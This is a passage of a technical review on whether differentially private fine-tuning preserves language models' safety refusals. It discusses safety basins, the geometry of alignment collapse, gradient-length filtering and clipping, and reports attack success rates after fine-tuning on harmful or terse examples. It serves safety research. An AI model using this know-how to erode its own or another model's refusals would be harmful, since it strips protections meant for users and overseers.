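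Peng and colleagues summarize a basin with a score called VISAGE, the average of 100 minus the ASR over random changes of up to α = 0.5. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85 and Vicuna-7B scored 73. After fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, Llama's ASR on the full list of 520 requests was 85.2% and Vicuna's was 89.2%. The model with the higher score had the lower ASR, as predicted, but two models and a four-point gap are weak evidence that the score predicts how well refusals survive fine-tuning.

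In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation to every weight, regardless of layer, which makes their test easier to compare with privacy noise. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score did not change until the standard deviation exceeded 0.001. Scores for math and general knowledge held until 0.0015. Coding was less robust, with its score falling from 0.88 to 0.80 at a standard deviation of 0.003 and to zero at 0.006.

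In the plain DP-SGD example, the noise accumulates to 0.0000185 per weight over 1,000 steps, about 1/54 of the level at which Qwen's safety score began to change.

When noise dominates Adam's updates, the noise accumulated in each weight after T steps at learning rate η is η√T. After 1,000 steps, this is about 0.0003 at a learning rate of 0.00001, which is still inside the flat region, and about 0.003 at a learning rate of 0.0001, which is outside it. The learning rate could therefore determine whether the noise is harmless, though these figures are calculated, not measured on a privately trained model.

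### Why distance does not settle behavior

Limiting how far updates move a model does not by itself limit how much its behavior changes, because the same distance does more harm in some directions than in others. When Chen, Wei and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction instead of drawing one at random, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted.

Fine-tuning falls somewhere between these cases. Researchers extended the paths from Qwen2.5-7B to several fine-tuned versions and rescaled them to the same lengths as the random changes. The path to the developer's own long-context version looked much like a random direction. The path to a version fine-tuned on Alpaca had a narrower, sharper basin. Moving along the path to a version trained for 10 steps on harmful examples quickly destroyed safety but left math, coding and general knowledge intact.

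They also prove a guarantee that holds in every direction, and it shows how little distance alone can promise. It applies to a smoothed model, meaning one with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s added to each weight. If the smoothed original has an average score of p, then after the weights move a distance r, the smoothed new model scores at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and s = 0.003, the guarantee falls below 50% once r exceeds about 0.004. (The paper also gives s as 0.03 for the same case, which would raise that distance to 0.04.) The data's part in the worked example may be as long as 1. At that distance the guaranteed score is practically zero with either value of s. The model may still be safe, but the bound on its movement cannot establish it.

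Peng and colleagues use a simpler comparison to show that the direction of an update matters. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples for five epochs, and its attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 95.4%. When they added 100 safe examples and trained for ten epochs, the rate ended at 0.2%, so the model stayed in the basin despite twice the data and twice the epochs.

Harmful directions are hard to identify in advance. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines an alignment direction as the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its unaligned base model. Moving the aligned model along this direction preserved safety over a long distance, whereas moving it along the path of harmful fine-tuning made safety fall quickly. The harmful paths were almost at right angles to the alignment direction, with a cosine of about 0.0006.

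The angle between a movement and the line can't alone explain why some movement is harmful. One paper concludes that movement at right angles to the line is the main danger, but the random directions in its test were also almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of about 0.008, and random changes leave a wide basin. In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given line.

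### Random noise and steady drift

These results suggest that privacy noise poses less risk to refusals than data-driven drift over the same distance. This is an inference, since none of these basin experiments used DP-SGD or measured refusals while varying the noise with clipping fixed.

Private training adds noise in every trained direction, but *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) reports that the gradients from fine-tuning lie mostly in a few directions. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) gives a formula in which the largest effect of random noise of size s in an m by n matrix, on an input of length 1, is about s(√m + √n).

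In one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix from the plain DP-SGD example, the accumulated noise has a total length of 0.076 but changes the layer's output by at most about 0.0024 for an input of length 1. If the data moved the matrix by the same total length along a single input and output direction, the output could change by 0.076, or 32 times as much.

Dadsetan and Rudzicz also separated the effect of noise from that of clipping. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to classify the sentiment of film reviews, once with clipping alone and once with clipping and noise, at thresholds of 0.1, 1 and 10 and with automatic clipping. In all four settings, noise slowed learning at first: the noisy run had a higher loss at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400, though the gap narrowed later. They measured only the new task, but slower learning could also make a short noisy run look safer.

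Noise may also be harmful. The basin tests start from the original aligned model, while DP-SGD adds noise as training changes the model. Bach and colleagues found a narrower basin after fine-tuning on examples with long gradients, so a model could become more sensitive to noise during training. LoRA confines the noise to a small set of directions, and nobody has shown that these are as safe as random ones. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DP-SGD fine-tuning reduced Gemma's accuracy by 70%, 10% and 30% on three general benchmarks. Those results do not separate the effects of noise and clipping, but they suggest that private updates do not always stay in a flat region.

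### The geometry of alignment collapse

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to explain why harmless fine-tuning so often moves a model in a direction that damages its safety. They argue against a null model in which safety depends on movement in only k sensitive directions out of d, and a fine-tuning update points in a random direction. On average, a share k/d of the update's squared length would then fall in the sensitive directions. With 100 sensitive directions and 7 billion weights, that share is about one part in 70 million, so under the null model harmless fine-tuning should almost never damage safety.

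In practice, fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety behavior. Springer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples weakened refusals, sometimes within a few steps. The damage varies greatly from task to task, and similarity between the fine-tuning data and safety data predicts it poorly. Changing one particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had little effect. Real updates are therefore not random with respect to the directions to which safety is sensitive.

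The null model fails for fine-tuning data, but it describes the privacy noise in plain DP-SGD almost exactly, because that noise is random in the way the null model requires. In the worked example, the noise moves the model by about 0.0002 within any 100 directions fixed in advance, whether the model has 10 million trained weights or 7 billion. The movement due to the data has length 1 and could in principle lie entirely within those directions, which would be over 5,000 times as much.

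The paper's own theory starts with an update that avoids the sensitive directions at first. The slope of the new task's loss changes as the weights move, so later updates can turn toward those directions. A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Let x be movement that helps with the new task and y movement in a sensitive direction, with a fine-tuning loss of

−x + xy

At the starting point, x = 0 and y = 0, the gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first increases x and does not change y. Once x has grown, the gradient's second component equals x, and training begins to push y below zero. Early in training, x grows in proportion to time t, and y is about −t²/2.

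Let the damage to safety be ½λy², where λ measures how sharply behavior changes in the y direction. The damage then grows as the fourth power of the training time t, so doubling t multiplies it by 16. A model can seem safe for a while and then get worse quickly, even though nothing in the process changes abruptly.

Springer and colleagues argue that the same fourth-power law holds for language models when safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, the first gradient nearly avoids them, and the curvature of the new task's loss turns training toward them. Their proof has a gap because it leaves an error term that can grow as t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the lower bound on the damage can be negative. The law holds in the two-weight model, where the damage depends only on y, but the general version needs a stronger assumption.

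Their experiments partly support the account. They estimated the curvature of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on 100 safe answers and found it concentrated in a few directions. After full fine-tuning, the overlap between the weight change and these directions generally separated the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones, though one Alpaca subset was an exception. The relationship was unclear under LoRA. They did not measure whether curvature had turned the training path toward these directions, which they say would take too much computation, so the results are better evidence that sensitive directions exist than that fine-tuning reaches them in the proposed way.

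The paper also calls the damage inevitable under its conditions, but its results vary a lot. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, full fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 1.11 to 1.77. With LoRA, training on the same data left the score at 1.10, and so did training on 100 math problems.

### Can clipping prevent the drift?

The theory assumes smooth gradient descent without clipping, noise or Adam, so it doesn't directly predict what DP-SGD would do. The two-weight model can at least show the effect of limiting gradient length.

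Suppose first that every example has the loss −x + xy. All the gradients are identical, so clipping shortens them without changing their direction. With C = 0.1 and the same learning rate, a short run moves x about a tenth as far as it would without clipping. Because y depends on the square of x, it moves a hundredth as far, and the damage is one ten-thousandth as large. But the model has also learned only a tenth as much. If training continues until x = 1, y reaches −0.41 with or without clipping.

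Now suppose that nine examples in ten have the loss −x and the tenth has −x + 10xy. The average loss is the same as before, so ordinary training follows the same path and again reaches y = −0.41 at x = 1. Per-example clipping with C = 1 leaves the nine ordinary gradients unchanged because they have length 1. The tenth gradient also starts at length 1 but grows as x increases, and clipping keeps its length at 1. When x reaches 1, y is only about −0.10, and the damage is roughly 19 times smaller than in ordinary training.

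Per-example clipping changes the direction of the path here because the push toward the sensitive direction comes from a minority of training examples with long gradients. It moved the end point in the three-target examples for the same reason. If most of the dataset pushes toward the sensitive direction, clipping only delays the drift. Batch clipping could not change the path's direction, since it only shortens the average gradient. That may be why Bach and colleagues found standard gradient clipping insufficient to preserve safety.

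## Which fine-tuning examples clipping holds back

Per-example clipping can protect a model's refusals only if the examples with the longest gradients cause much of the damage. Bach and colleagues tested this most directly and found that long gradients predicted lost refusals. But their method removes examples instead of clipping them, and none of the refusal experiments below used DP-SGD or added privacy noise.

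### Gradient length as a predictor

Bach and colleagues compared the fifths of Dolly, each with 3,000 examples, on two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured each example's gradient at the original model's weights. Every run used the same learning rate, three epochs and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to assess the models' answers to the AdvBench requests, and they also computed VISAGE, which scores the size of the safety basin.

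| Fine-tuning data | Qwen ASR | Qwen VISAGE | Llama ASR | Llama VISAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 78.5 | 3.2% | 67.7 |
| Longest gradients | 18.4% | 48.8 | 15.1% | 48.9 |
| Random | 12.7% | 57.0 | 9.8% | 52.8 |
| Near the median | 5.8% | 65.5 | 4.9% | 59.3 |

The sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the differences. Only about a fifth of the random set comes from the longest-gradient group, yet in both models its ASR is about halfway between those of the other two sets. A minority of examples with long gradients seems to have a disproportionate effect, which is when per-example clipping should help.

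A longer experiment also tested examples with the shortest gradients. The models learned four datasets in turn: Dolly, then grade-school math, medical questions and reading comprehension. This time the researchers used LoRA and filtered each batch during training. They first dropped examples whose loss was more than one standard deviation from the batch's mean, which removed about a third. From the rest they kept the examples closest to the median gradient length, up to a fifth of the original batch. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen2.5-7B's ASR was 36.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 10.2% with near-median examples and 8.4% with the shortest gradients. Llama's figures were 44.2%, 18.3% and 13.3%. Training on the shortest gradients was safest, but it lowered accuracy on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points, so some of the extra safety may come from learning less.

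For a third model, Qwen3-4B, they also varied how much of each batch to keep. Keeping three fifths instead of one fifth raised the model's ASR only from 6.0% to 6.6%, compared with 16.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. The loss filter alone leaves about 68% of the batch, so a run that keeps 60% removes few further examples based on gradient length. Most of the benefit in that model therefore seems to come from dropping the examples with extreme losses. This is mildly encouraging for clipping, which also acts on extremes, although it shrinks gradients instead of removing examples.

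### Do long gradients undo alignment?

Bach and colleagues suggest that an example with a long gradient involves behavior that safety training changed, and that training on it moves the model back toward its pretrained state. They offer two kinds of evidence.

The first is KL divergence, which measures how much two models' predicted probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. After training on long-gradient examples, Qwen's divergence was 0.14 from its pretrained version and 0.25 from its aligned version. After training on near-median examples, the values were 0.18 and 0.17. Llama shifted in the same direction but always stayed much closer to its aligned version. However, training Qwen on the random set gave nearly the same divergences as the long-gradient set, 0.15 and 0.23, but an attack success rate about a third lower, so closeness to the pretrained model is only loosely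 related to lost refusals.

The second is the direction of the gradients. For 500 Dolly examples, the researchers compared each gradient with the line from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones. Over all the weights the cosine was about 0.006, which means little in so large a space, so they looked only at the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the network. In Qwen's final layer, longer gradients tended to have a higher cosine with that line, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.39 in two parts of the attention mechanism. In Llama's final layer the correlations were 0.33 in one part and 0.18 in another. The middle layers showed no effect. These are modest relationships: a correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the variation, and 0.18 for about 3%. (The main text attributes the Qwen figures to the 7B model, but the appendix describes a 1.5B model.)

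The paper's definitions also imply the reverse of the proposed explanation. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive cosine means a step away from the pretrained weights. The code may flip a sign that the paper leaves out, but either way the direction analysis is weak support for a pull toward pretraining. The link between gradient length and lost refusals does not depend on this analysis.

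### Short answers and wordy models

Bach and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to sort 10,000 Dolly examples into three groups by gradient length, to find out what the long-gradient examples had in common. The last column is a count of tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads and writes.

| Group | Mean gradient length | Mean loss | Mean tokens in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short gradients | 1.35 | 1.67 | 201.7 |
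| Near the median | 3.89 | 2.33 | 54.6 |
| Long gradients | 16.77 | 5.23 | 11.5 |

Most of the examples with long gradients have short target answers. Classification tasks make up 28.6% of these examples, and questions about a supplied passage another 15.2%. An aligned model tends to answer in full sentences, so it assigns a low probability to a one-word target, and the loss is high. The researchers call this a format mismatch and find nothing unusual in the examples' content.

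Answer length also affects the gradient more directly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that even in harmless fine-tuning, gradients are largest on the first few tokens of an answer. These tokens make up most of a short answer, but in a long one hundreds of later tokens dilute them, provided the training program averages the loss over the answer, as most do. As a rough estimate, if the gradients of separate tokens were unrelated, averaging over n of them would divide the gradient's length by √n. Going from 201.7 tokens to 11.5 would then make the gradient 4.2 times as long. The loss is also 3.1 times as high, and multiplying the two factors gives 13, close to the observed ratio of 12.4.

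Whether per-example clipping restrains terse examples depends on whether the training code averages the loss over the tokens or sums it. Summing would reverse the ranking of the three groups. Multiplying each group's mean gradient length by its mean number of tokens gives about 272 for the short-gradient group, 212 for the middle group and 193 for the long-gradient group. The long answers would then have the longest gradients, and clipping would hold back the examples that did the least damage in these experiments.

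*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers scored harmless examples from Dolly and Alpaca by squared gradient length. Over 90% of the top 100 had very short answers, and fine-tuning on those 100 weakened refusals much more than fine-tuning on random examples did. Random examples with answers of fewer than four tokens were also especially damaging, which suggests that brevity itself is a cause. Models trained this way comply with harmful requests in only a word or two and do badly at ordinary tasks, so the practical harm is smaller than the safety score suggests.

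Brevity explains only part of the damage. Guan and colleagues found at least as much damage after they adjusted their ranking to stop favoring short answers. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) filtered a large dataset by gradient direction instead of length. Attack success also fell, and the removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of 11 subsets. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies another kind of conflict, in which fine-tuning teaches the model to answer harmless requests it initially refuses. Clipping would probably hold back many of these examples, because a model that is about to refuse gives the first words of a helpful answer a low probability. It is less likely to hold back an example whose gradient points in a harmful direction but is of ordinary length.

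### How clipping changes the balance

The mean gradient lengths from the audit give a rough estimate of what per-example clipping would do, assuming that the three groups are equally large and that every example has its group's mean length. The table gives each group's share of the total gradient length.

| Group | No clipping | C = 3.89 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short gradients | 6.1% | 14.8% | 33.3% |
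| Near the median | 17.7% | 42.6% | 33.3% |
| Long gradients | 76.2% | 42.6% | 33.3% |

Without clipping, the terse examples account for three quarters of the total gradient length. At C = 3.89 they have the same share as the middle group, and at C = 1 all three groups have equal shares. The short-gradient examples, which preserved safety best, gain the most, rising from 6% to a third. The shift is large and in the right direction, though a group's share of gradient length can differ from its share of the model's movement because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel.

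Standard clipping also can never make a long-gradient example count for less than an ordinary one. Once C is below the shortest gradient, every example counts equally, and lowering C further doesn't change the balance. If terse examples make up a third of the dataset, they keep at least a third of the total weight, whereas the filter used by Bach and colleagues can reduce their share to zero.

Even this effect disappears when the whole dataset is terse. Many private fine-tuning experiments train on sentence classification, where every target is a one-word label. If all the gradients are large, clipping shrinks them all and leaves their relative weights roughly unchanged. Clipping should protect the model's existing behavior most when a dataset of long answers has a few terse ones mixed in.

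Clipping may also hold back examples that teach safety. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) measured gradients for different answers to the same four harmful prompts, using the pretrained model Llama-3-8B. The gradient's length was 58.56 for a stock refusal, 54.37 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, and 7.34 for a safe answer written for the particular prompt. With a clipping threshold of C = 7.34, the stock refusal's gradient would shrink by 87%, while the tailored answer's would be unchanged. The measurement covers only the model's output layer and very few prompts, so the exact ratio means little.

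If a model already refuses reliably, a refusal example would have a small gradient, and clipping would not shrink it. If fine-tuning then weakens the refusals, the loss on that example rises and its gradient grows, so clipping would limit the correction when it is most needed. This could matter even with very few safety examples. Guo and colleagues broke their models' refusals with 100 harmless examples, then brought the attack success rate back to 0% by training on just 10 safety examples.

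### The clipping test

Bach and colleagues compared gradient clipping with their filter on Qwen2.5-7B and concluded that clipping is not enough. A caption labels the numbers as results on Dolly, but they match the averages over all four datasets.

| Method | ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, clipped at 1.0 | 36.7% | 13.6 |
| Clipped at 0.5 | 31.2% | 13.8 |
| Clipped at 0.1 | 32.4% | Not given |
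| Random sampling | 31.1% | 14.3 |
| Near-median gradients | 10.2% | 7.1 |

The best clipping result is 5.5 points below the baseline, and both have a spread of nearly 14 points. The researchers attribute the high spread more to differences between the four training stages than to unstable runs, so it isn't simply a margin of error. But a 5.5-point gap is still weak evidence that the lower threshold helped. Random sampling, which drops examples without regard to their gradients, did equally well.

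The advantage of gradient-based selection over random sampling is much larger here, about 21 points, but it varies with the data. With Alpaca in place of Dolly, ordinary fine-tuning gave an ASR of 39.8%, random sampling 19.0% and near-median selection 10.4%. Random sampling alone therefore achieved about 70% of the reduction in that run.

The comparison has no unclipped run, since the baseline already clips at 1.0. The optimizer makes the three thresholds even harder to tell apart. If nearly every gradient in the run was longer than 1.0, lowering the threshold to 0.1 made nearly all of the clipped gradients ten times smaller, and AdamW cancels a constant factor like this. The runs would then have been almost identical, and the differences between them mostly due to chance.

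It also matters whether the program clipped each example's gradient or the average for the batch. Bach and colleagues don't specify which, and the conference's entry for their paper lists no code that would settle it. Batch clipping is much more likely. It is the usual practice, so they would probably have explained a choice to clip per example. In addition, 1.0 is a common default for batch clipping, and they describe clipping as a way to limit the size of the step.

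If the test used batch clipping, its result is expected, because batch clipping shortens every example's contribution by the same factor. By the audit's estimate, terse examples would still account for 76.2% of the total gradient length at any threshold. The test would then give good reason to doubt that a lower batch threshold protects refusals, but it would not measure the effect of per-example clipping, the part of DP-SGD that changes the balance between examples.

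One of the researchers' objections, that a clipped example still teaches the model the same thing but more weakly, also applies to per-example clipping. A fair guess is that the result with per-example clipping would fall between the baseline's 36.7% and the filter's 10.2%. Repeating the four-dataset run with per-example clipping and no noise would show where it falls.

### When ordinary examples also do damage

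In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues argue roughly that refusals erode no matter which examples the model sees, which would weaken the case for clipping. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Both versions had an attack success rate of 0% before the test. Each model was fine-tuned on sets of 100 Alpaca examples. One selection method took the examples whose gradients pointed least in the direction of harmful training data. A second took the lowest-ranked examples under Guan and colleagues' ranking, which combines gradient length with answer length.

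| Model | Random 100 | Least similar to harmful data | Bottom of the length-based ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing by direction helped in all three models. In the best case, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 83.0% to 54.2%, removing about a third of the damage, but the model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests. In the model with the most safety training, it removed only about a seventh of the damage.

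The length-based ranking is closer to what clipping does, but its results are worse, helping two of the three models and hurting the third. It isn't a clean test of gradient length, because the examples at the bottom have both short gradients and short answers, and short answers can do damage on their own. Guo and colleagues also report that examples from the top of the rankings did about as much harm as random ones, but they give no figures.

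They conclude that general drift is enough to cause the damage, while conflicting gradients affect how severe it is. That seems right for their harsh setting, which used full fine-tuning with updates strong enough to lower the original model's general knowledge as well. The selection experiment does not cover LoRA, under which 100 random examples did far less damage to the original model.

How much ordinary examples matter also depends on the model. Guan and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, again with full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Random examples left its average harmfulness at 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.18 before fine-tuning. Their top-ranked examples raised it to 3.47. Almost all the damage to Llama-2 came from unusual examples, while most of the damage to Llama-3.1 would have happened with any examples.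 Clipping could therefore prevent much more of the damage to Llama-2.

Suppose a dataset has 90 ordinary examples with gradients of length 1 and 10 unusual examples with gradients of length 10. Each unusual gradient pushes the model 5 units in a direction that damages refusals.

- If each ordinary example pushes 0.1 units in that direction, the total push is 9 + 50 = 59. Clipping at C = 1 reduces it to 9 + 5 = 14, a cut of 76%.
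- If each ordinary example pushes 0.5 units, the total is 45 + 50 = 95. Clipping reduces it to 45 + 5 = 50, a cut of 47%.

Clipping slows learning, so a developer may raise the learning rate to compensate. Doubling the rate raises the push to 28 in the first case, still less than half of what it was without clipping. In the second case the push rises to 100, slightly more than without clipping. So when ordinary examples cause much of the drift, clipping protects refusals only if the developer doesn't compensate for the slower training.

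The learning rate can change how much a model forgets even when the data stay the same. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and then tested earlier abilities such as coding and general knowledge, though not refusals. On average, a lower learning rate and a smaller batch lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. Li and colleagues got private training to work on language models with the opposite settings, high learning rates and very large batches. The evidence on batch size is mixed, since Qi and colleagues found that smaller batches generally did more harm to refusals. They agree with Joshi and colleagues that high learning rates do more damage, so a private run's learning rate could undo some of the benefit of clipping terse examples.

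## What private fine-tuning keeps, loses and distorts

The one study that tested a large language model's knowledge after private fine-tuning found that the model kept facts from pretraining but had more difficulty learning new ones. Image models can lose more, partly because their fine-tuning usually starts with an untrained output layer. Most of these experiments used clipping and noise together, and the clearest results for clipping alone concern memorized speech.

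### Features and a new output layer

Most layers of a neural network turn the input into features, which are numbers that describe it, and the last layer combines the features into an answer. A pretrained image model needs a new output layer to sort pictures into ten new categories, and developers often start that layer with random values. Training then adjusts the features to suit an output layer that is still wrong.

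*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) describes this problem in non-private training. For example, suppose pretraining has produced the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and a new output layer multiplies it by v. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, so the feature is already perfect and v should be 1. The only input in the fine-tuning data is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

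If v starts at 0, training raises v and b₁ together until their product is 1, at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The model then fits its fine-tuning data exactly, but for the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 it gives 0.79 instead of 1, because b₂ has not changed and v is too small. Training v alone first, which is called linear probing, avoids this error because v reaches 1 and the model fits the data without any change to the features. For perfect pretrained features, the 2022 paper proves that the error on unfamiliar inputs stays above zero throughout full fine-tuning if the output layer starts at random, and stays at zero if linear probing comes first.

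Fine-tuning can distort pretrained features even without clipping or noise. Ke, Hou and colleagues (2024) studied what private training adds to this distortion in *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning*. A later version, *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-Tuning with Langevin Diffusion*, concludes that private full fine-tuning can distort pretrained features because they are mismatched with the random output layer. It also proves that training the output layer first can reduce the distortion. The proofs in the later version cover two-layer networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

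The 2024 analysis uses a simpler two-layer network, f(x) = ⟨v, Bx⟩, where B turns d inputs into k features and v combines them. It includes privacy noise of strength σ but leaves out clipping. After long training, the expected loss is at most

output layer only: γ + kσ²

all weights: σ² · [(1 + d)‖XᵀY‖ + d] / c

Here γ is the lowest loss that the frozen features allow, X and Y are the training inputs and targets, and c is a positive number that shrinks as the noise grows. Training only the output layer cannot bring the loss below γ, but the noise then affects only k weights. Training every layer removes that floor but adds noise to the features as well. With good features and strong noise, the bound for training only the output layer is lower. Both bounds are upper limits, so this does not prove that training only the output layer ends with a lower loss, as Ke and colleagues acknowledge.

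The analysis also shows that noise changes the balance between the layers. Without noise, and with very small steps, the difference between v² and b₁² stays constant in the two-input model, which is why training stopped at 0.79 and 1.27. With noise, the difference no longer stays constant. Each feature in the larger network has d incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so equal noise in every weight adds to the squared length of the incoming weights d times as fast as it adds to the square of the outgoing weight.

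The experiments used ordinary DP-SGD, with both clipping and noise. In one, Ke and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet without labels. They trained it for ten epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The combined method trained the output layer for five epochs and all the weights for the other five. The table gives accuracy on the new task.

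| Noise σ | Output layer only | Output layer first, then all weights | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private training | 82.4% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 0.3 | 61.1% | 66.1% | 53.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 59.8% | 30.9% |

Raising σ from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered accuracy by 39 points when every weight was trainable, but by only one point when the features were frozen. The top row differs from the others in clipping as well as noise. With frozen features, accuracy dropped 21 points between the top row and σ = 0.1. Because a further tenfold increase in noise had so little effect, most of that drop probably comes from clipping, or from learning rates that were too low for clipped gradients.

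Training the output layer first helped most at moderate noise, beating full fine-tuning by 13 points at σ = 0.3. But the combined run also exposed the features to noise for only half as long, so an aligned output layer may not explain the whole gain. None of these runs tested the model's old abilities, and a low score on new pictures is only indirect evidence of damaged features.

*Why Does Private Fine-Tuning Resist Differential Privacy Noise?* (Zhao et al., 2025) examines the features themselves, in vision transformers that were also pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on part of CIFAR-10. Noise degraded the features significantly when the training settings were poorly chosen, especially under strong privacy. The effect was limited when the settings were well tuned, so private training does not seem to inevitably cause severe distortion.

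### Language models that keep their output layer

A language model that generates text already has an output layer, which scores every token in its vocabulary, and fine-tuning on more text keeps that layer. In the two-input model, this is like starting with v = 1. The features and the output layer already fit each other, so the problem Ke and colleagues identify should mostly be absent when a developer privately fine-tunes a chat model.

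This problem can still arise when a developer turns a language model into a classifier by adding a new output layer. Li and colleagues used fill-in-the-word tasks, which avoid it by reusing the pretrained layer. This may be part of why those tasks helped private training so much.

The effect of noise on the balance between layers does not depend on how the output layer is initialized, so it could also occur in chat models. How much it matters depends on the amount of noise. The noise was small in the plain DP-SGD example with 7 billion weights, but it could be far larger with Adam and a high learning rate.

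An existing output layer can also be a poor fit for new data, such as one-word answers, and the large early errors then change the features too. Ke and colleagues did not test this case, and they experimented only with image models.

### New facts and old facts

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested a model on both the facts it learned during private fine-tuning and the facts it had learned earlier. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data are public and end in 2020, so they could choose 124 Wikipedia articles on AI topics and 231 on science that could not have been in those data. They mixed these with 20,000 other Wikipedia articles, most of which were probably in the pretraining data, and fine-tuned GPT-J with LoRA to write an article from its title.

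Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct split each generated article into separate claims and checked each claim against the real article. The factual score is the percentage of claims that the real article supports. The evaluation also included 250 older articles that were in the pretraining data but not the fine-tuning data.

| Model | New AI articles | New science articles | Old articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-J | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |
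| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy or the new articles | 30.3 | 52.6 | Not given |

The private models scored lower than the non-private model on the new articles. The differences were statistically significant, except at ε = 16 on AI topics in the topic-by-topic comparison.

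At ε = 8 the AI score fell below the original model's. Ramesh and colleagues say this could be chance, or a sign that noise hid the information in the AI articles. The bottom row suggests that fine-tuning itself may also have lowered the score, since fine-tuning on other Wikipedia articles without privacy reduced it to 30.3. The model at ε = 8 scored 1.3 points higher than that, so it may still have learned a little about the new topics.

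Five computer science graduate students checked a sample of 30 articles on AI topics. Among the better articles, they judged 51% of the non-private model's claims to be true, compared with 43% at ε = 16. The source article supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of those at ε = 16. The students' judgments often differed from the automatic ones, but the non-private model scored higher in both.

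The private models wrote nearly as many claims per article as the non-private model. They filled gaps in what they had learned with false claims, and often repeated the same ones. When the title was "AlphaEvolve", the name of an AI system, both private models described a video game, and the one at ε = 16 repeatedly wrote that the game had two types of enemies. The non-private model described an AI model but got its purpose wrong.

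It is hard to tell how much of this comes from clipping and noise, because the private and non-private runs also used quite different training settings. The non-private run used batches of 8 for 15 epochs, while the private runs used batches of 4,096 for 20 epochs, so the non-private model took about 384 times as many steps. The LoRA scaling factor, which multiplies the effect of the added matrices, was also 16 times larger in the private runs. The two private runs shared their main settings, so comparing them is a cleaner test of noise. Going from ε = 16 to ε = 8 lowered the AI score by 2.2 points and the science score by 0.1.

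The last column matters most for retained behavior. Private fine-tuning caused no significant loss on the old articles, and Ramesh and colleagues conclude that its noise did not disrupt knowledge from pretraining. But ordinary fine-tuning caused no loss there either, so the result is not evidence that private training protects old knowledge. The test was also fairly easy, because the fine-tuning data consisted largely of similar articles, and training on them may have helped the model retain what it knew. A small loss could also have gone unnoticed, since scores for other models on the same 250 articles had a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

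GPT-J has no trained refusals, so the study cannot show whether private fine-tuning would preserve them. How much factual knowledge a model keeps is a poor guide to whether it keeps its refusals. In the LoRA experiment by Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1 lost many of its refusals while keeping nearly all of its general knowledge.

### How much of the trouble comes from noise

In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues varied the noise while keeping the clipping threshold at C = 1. They trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Some facts appeared once per epoch and others up to 60 times.

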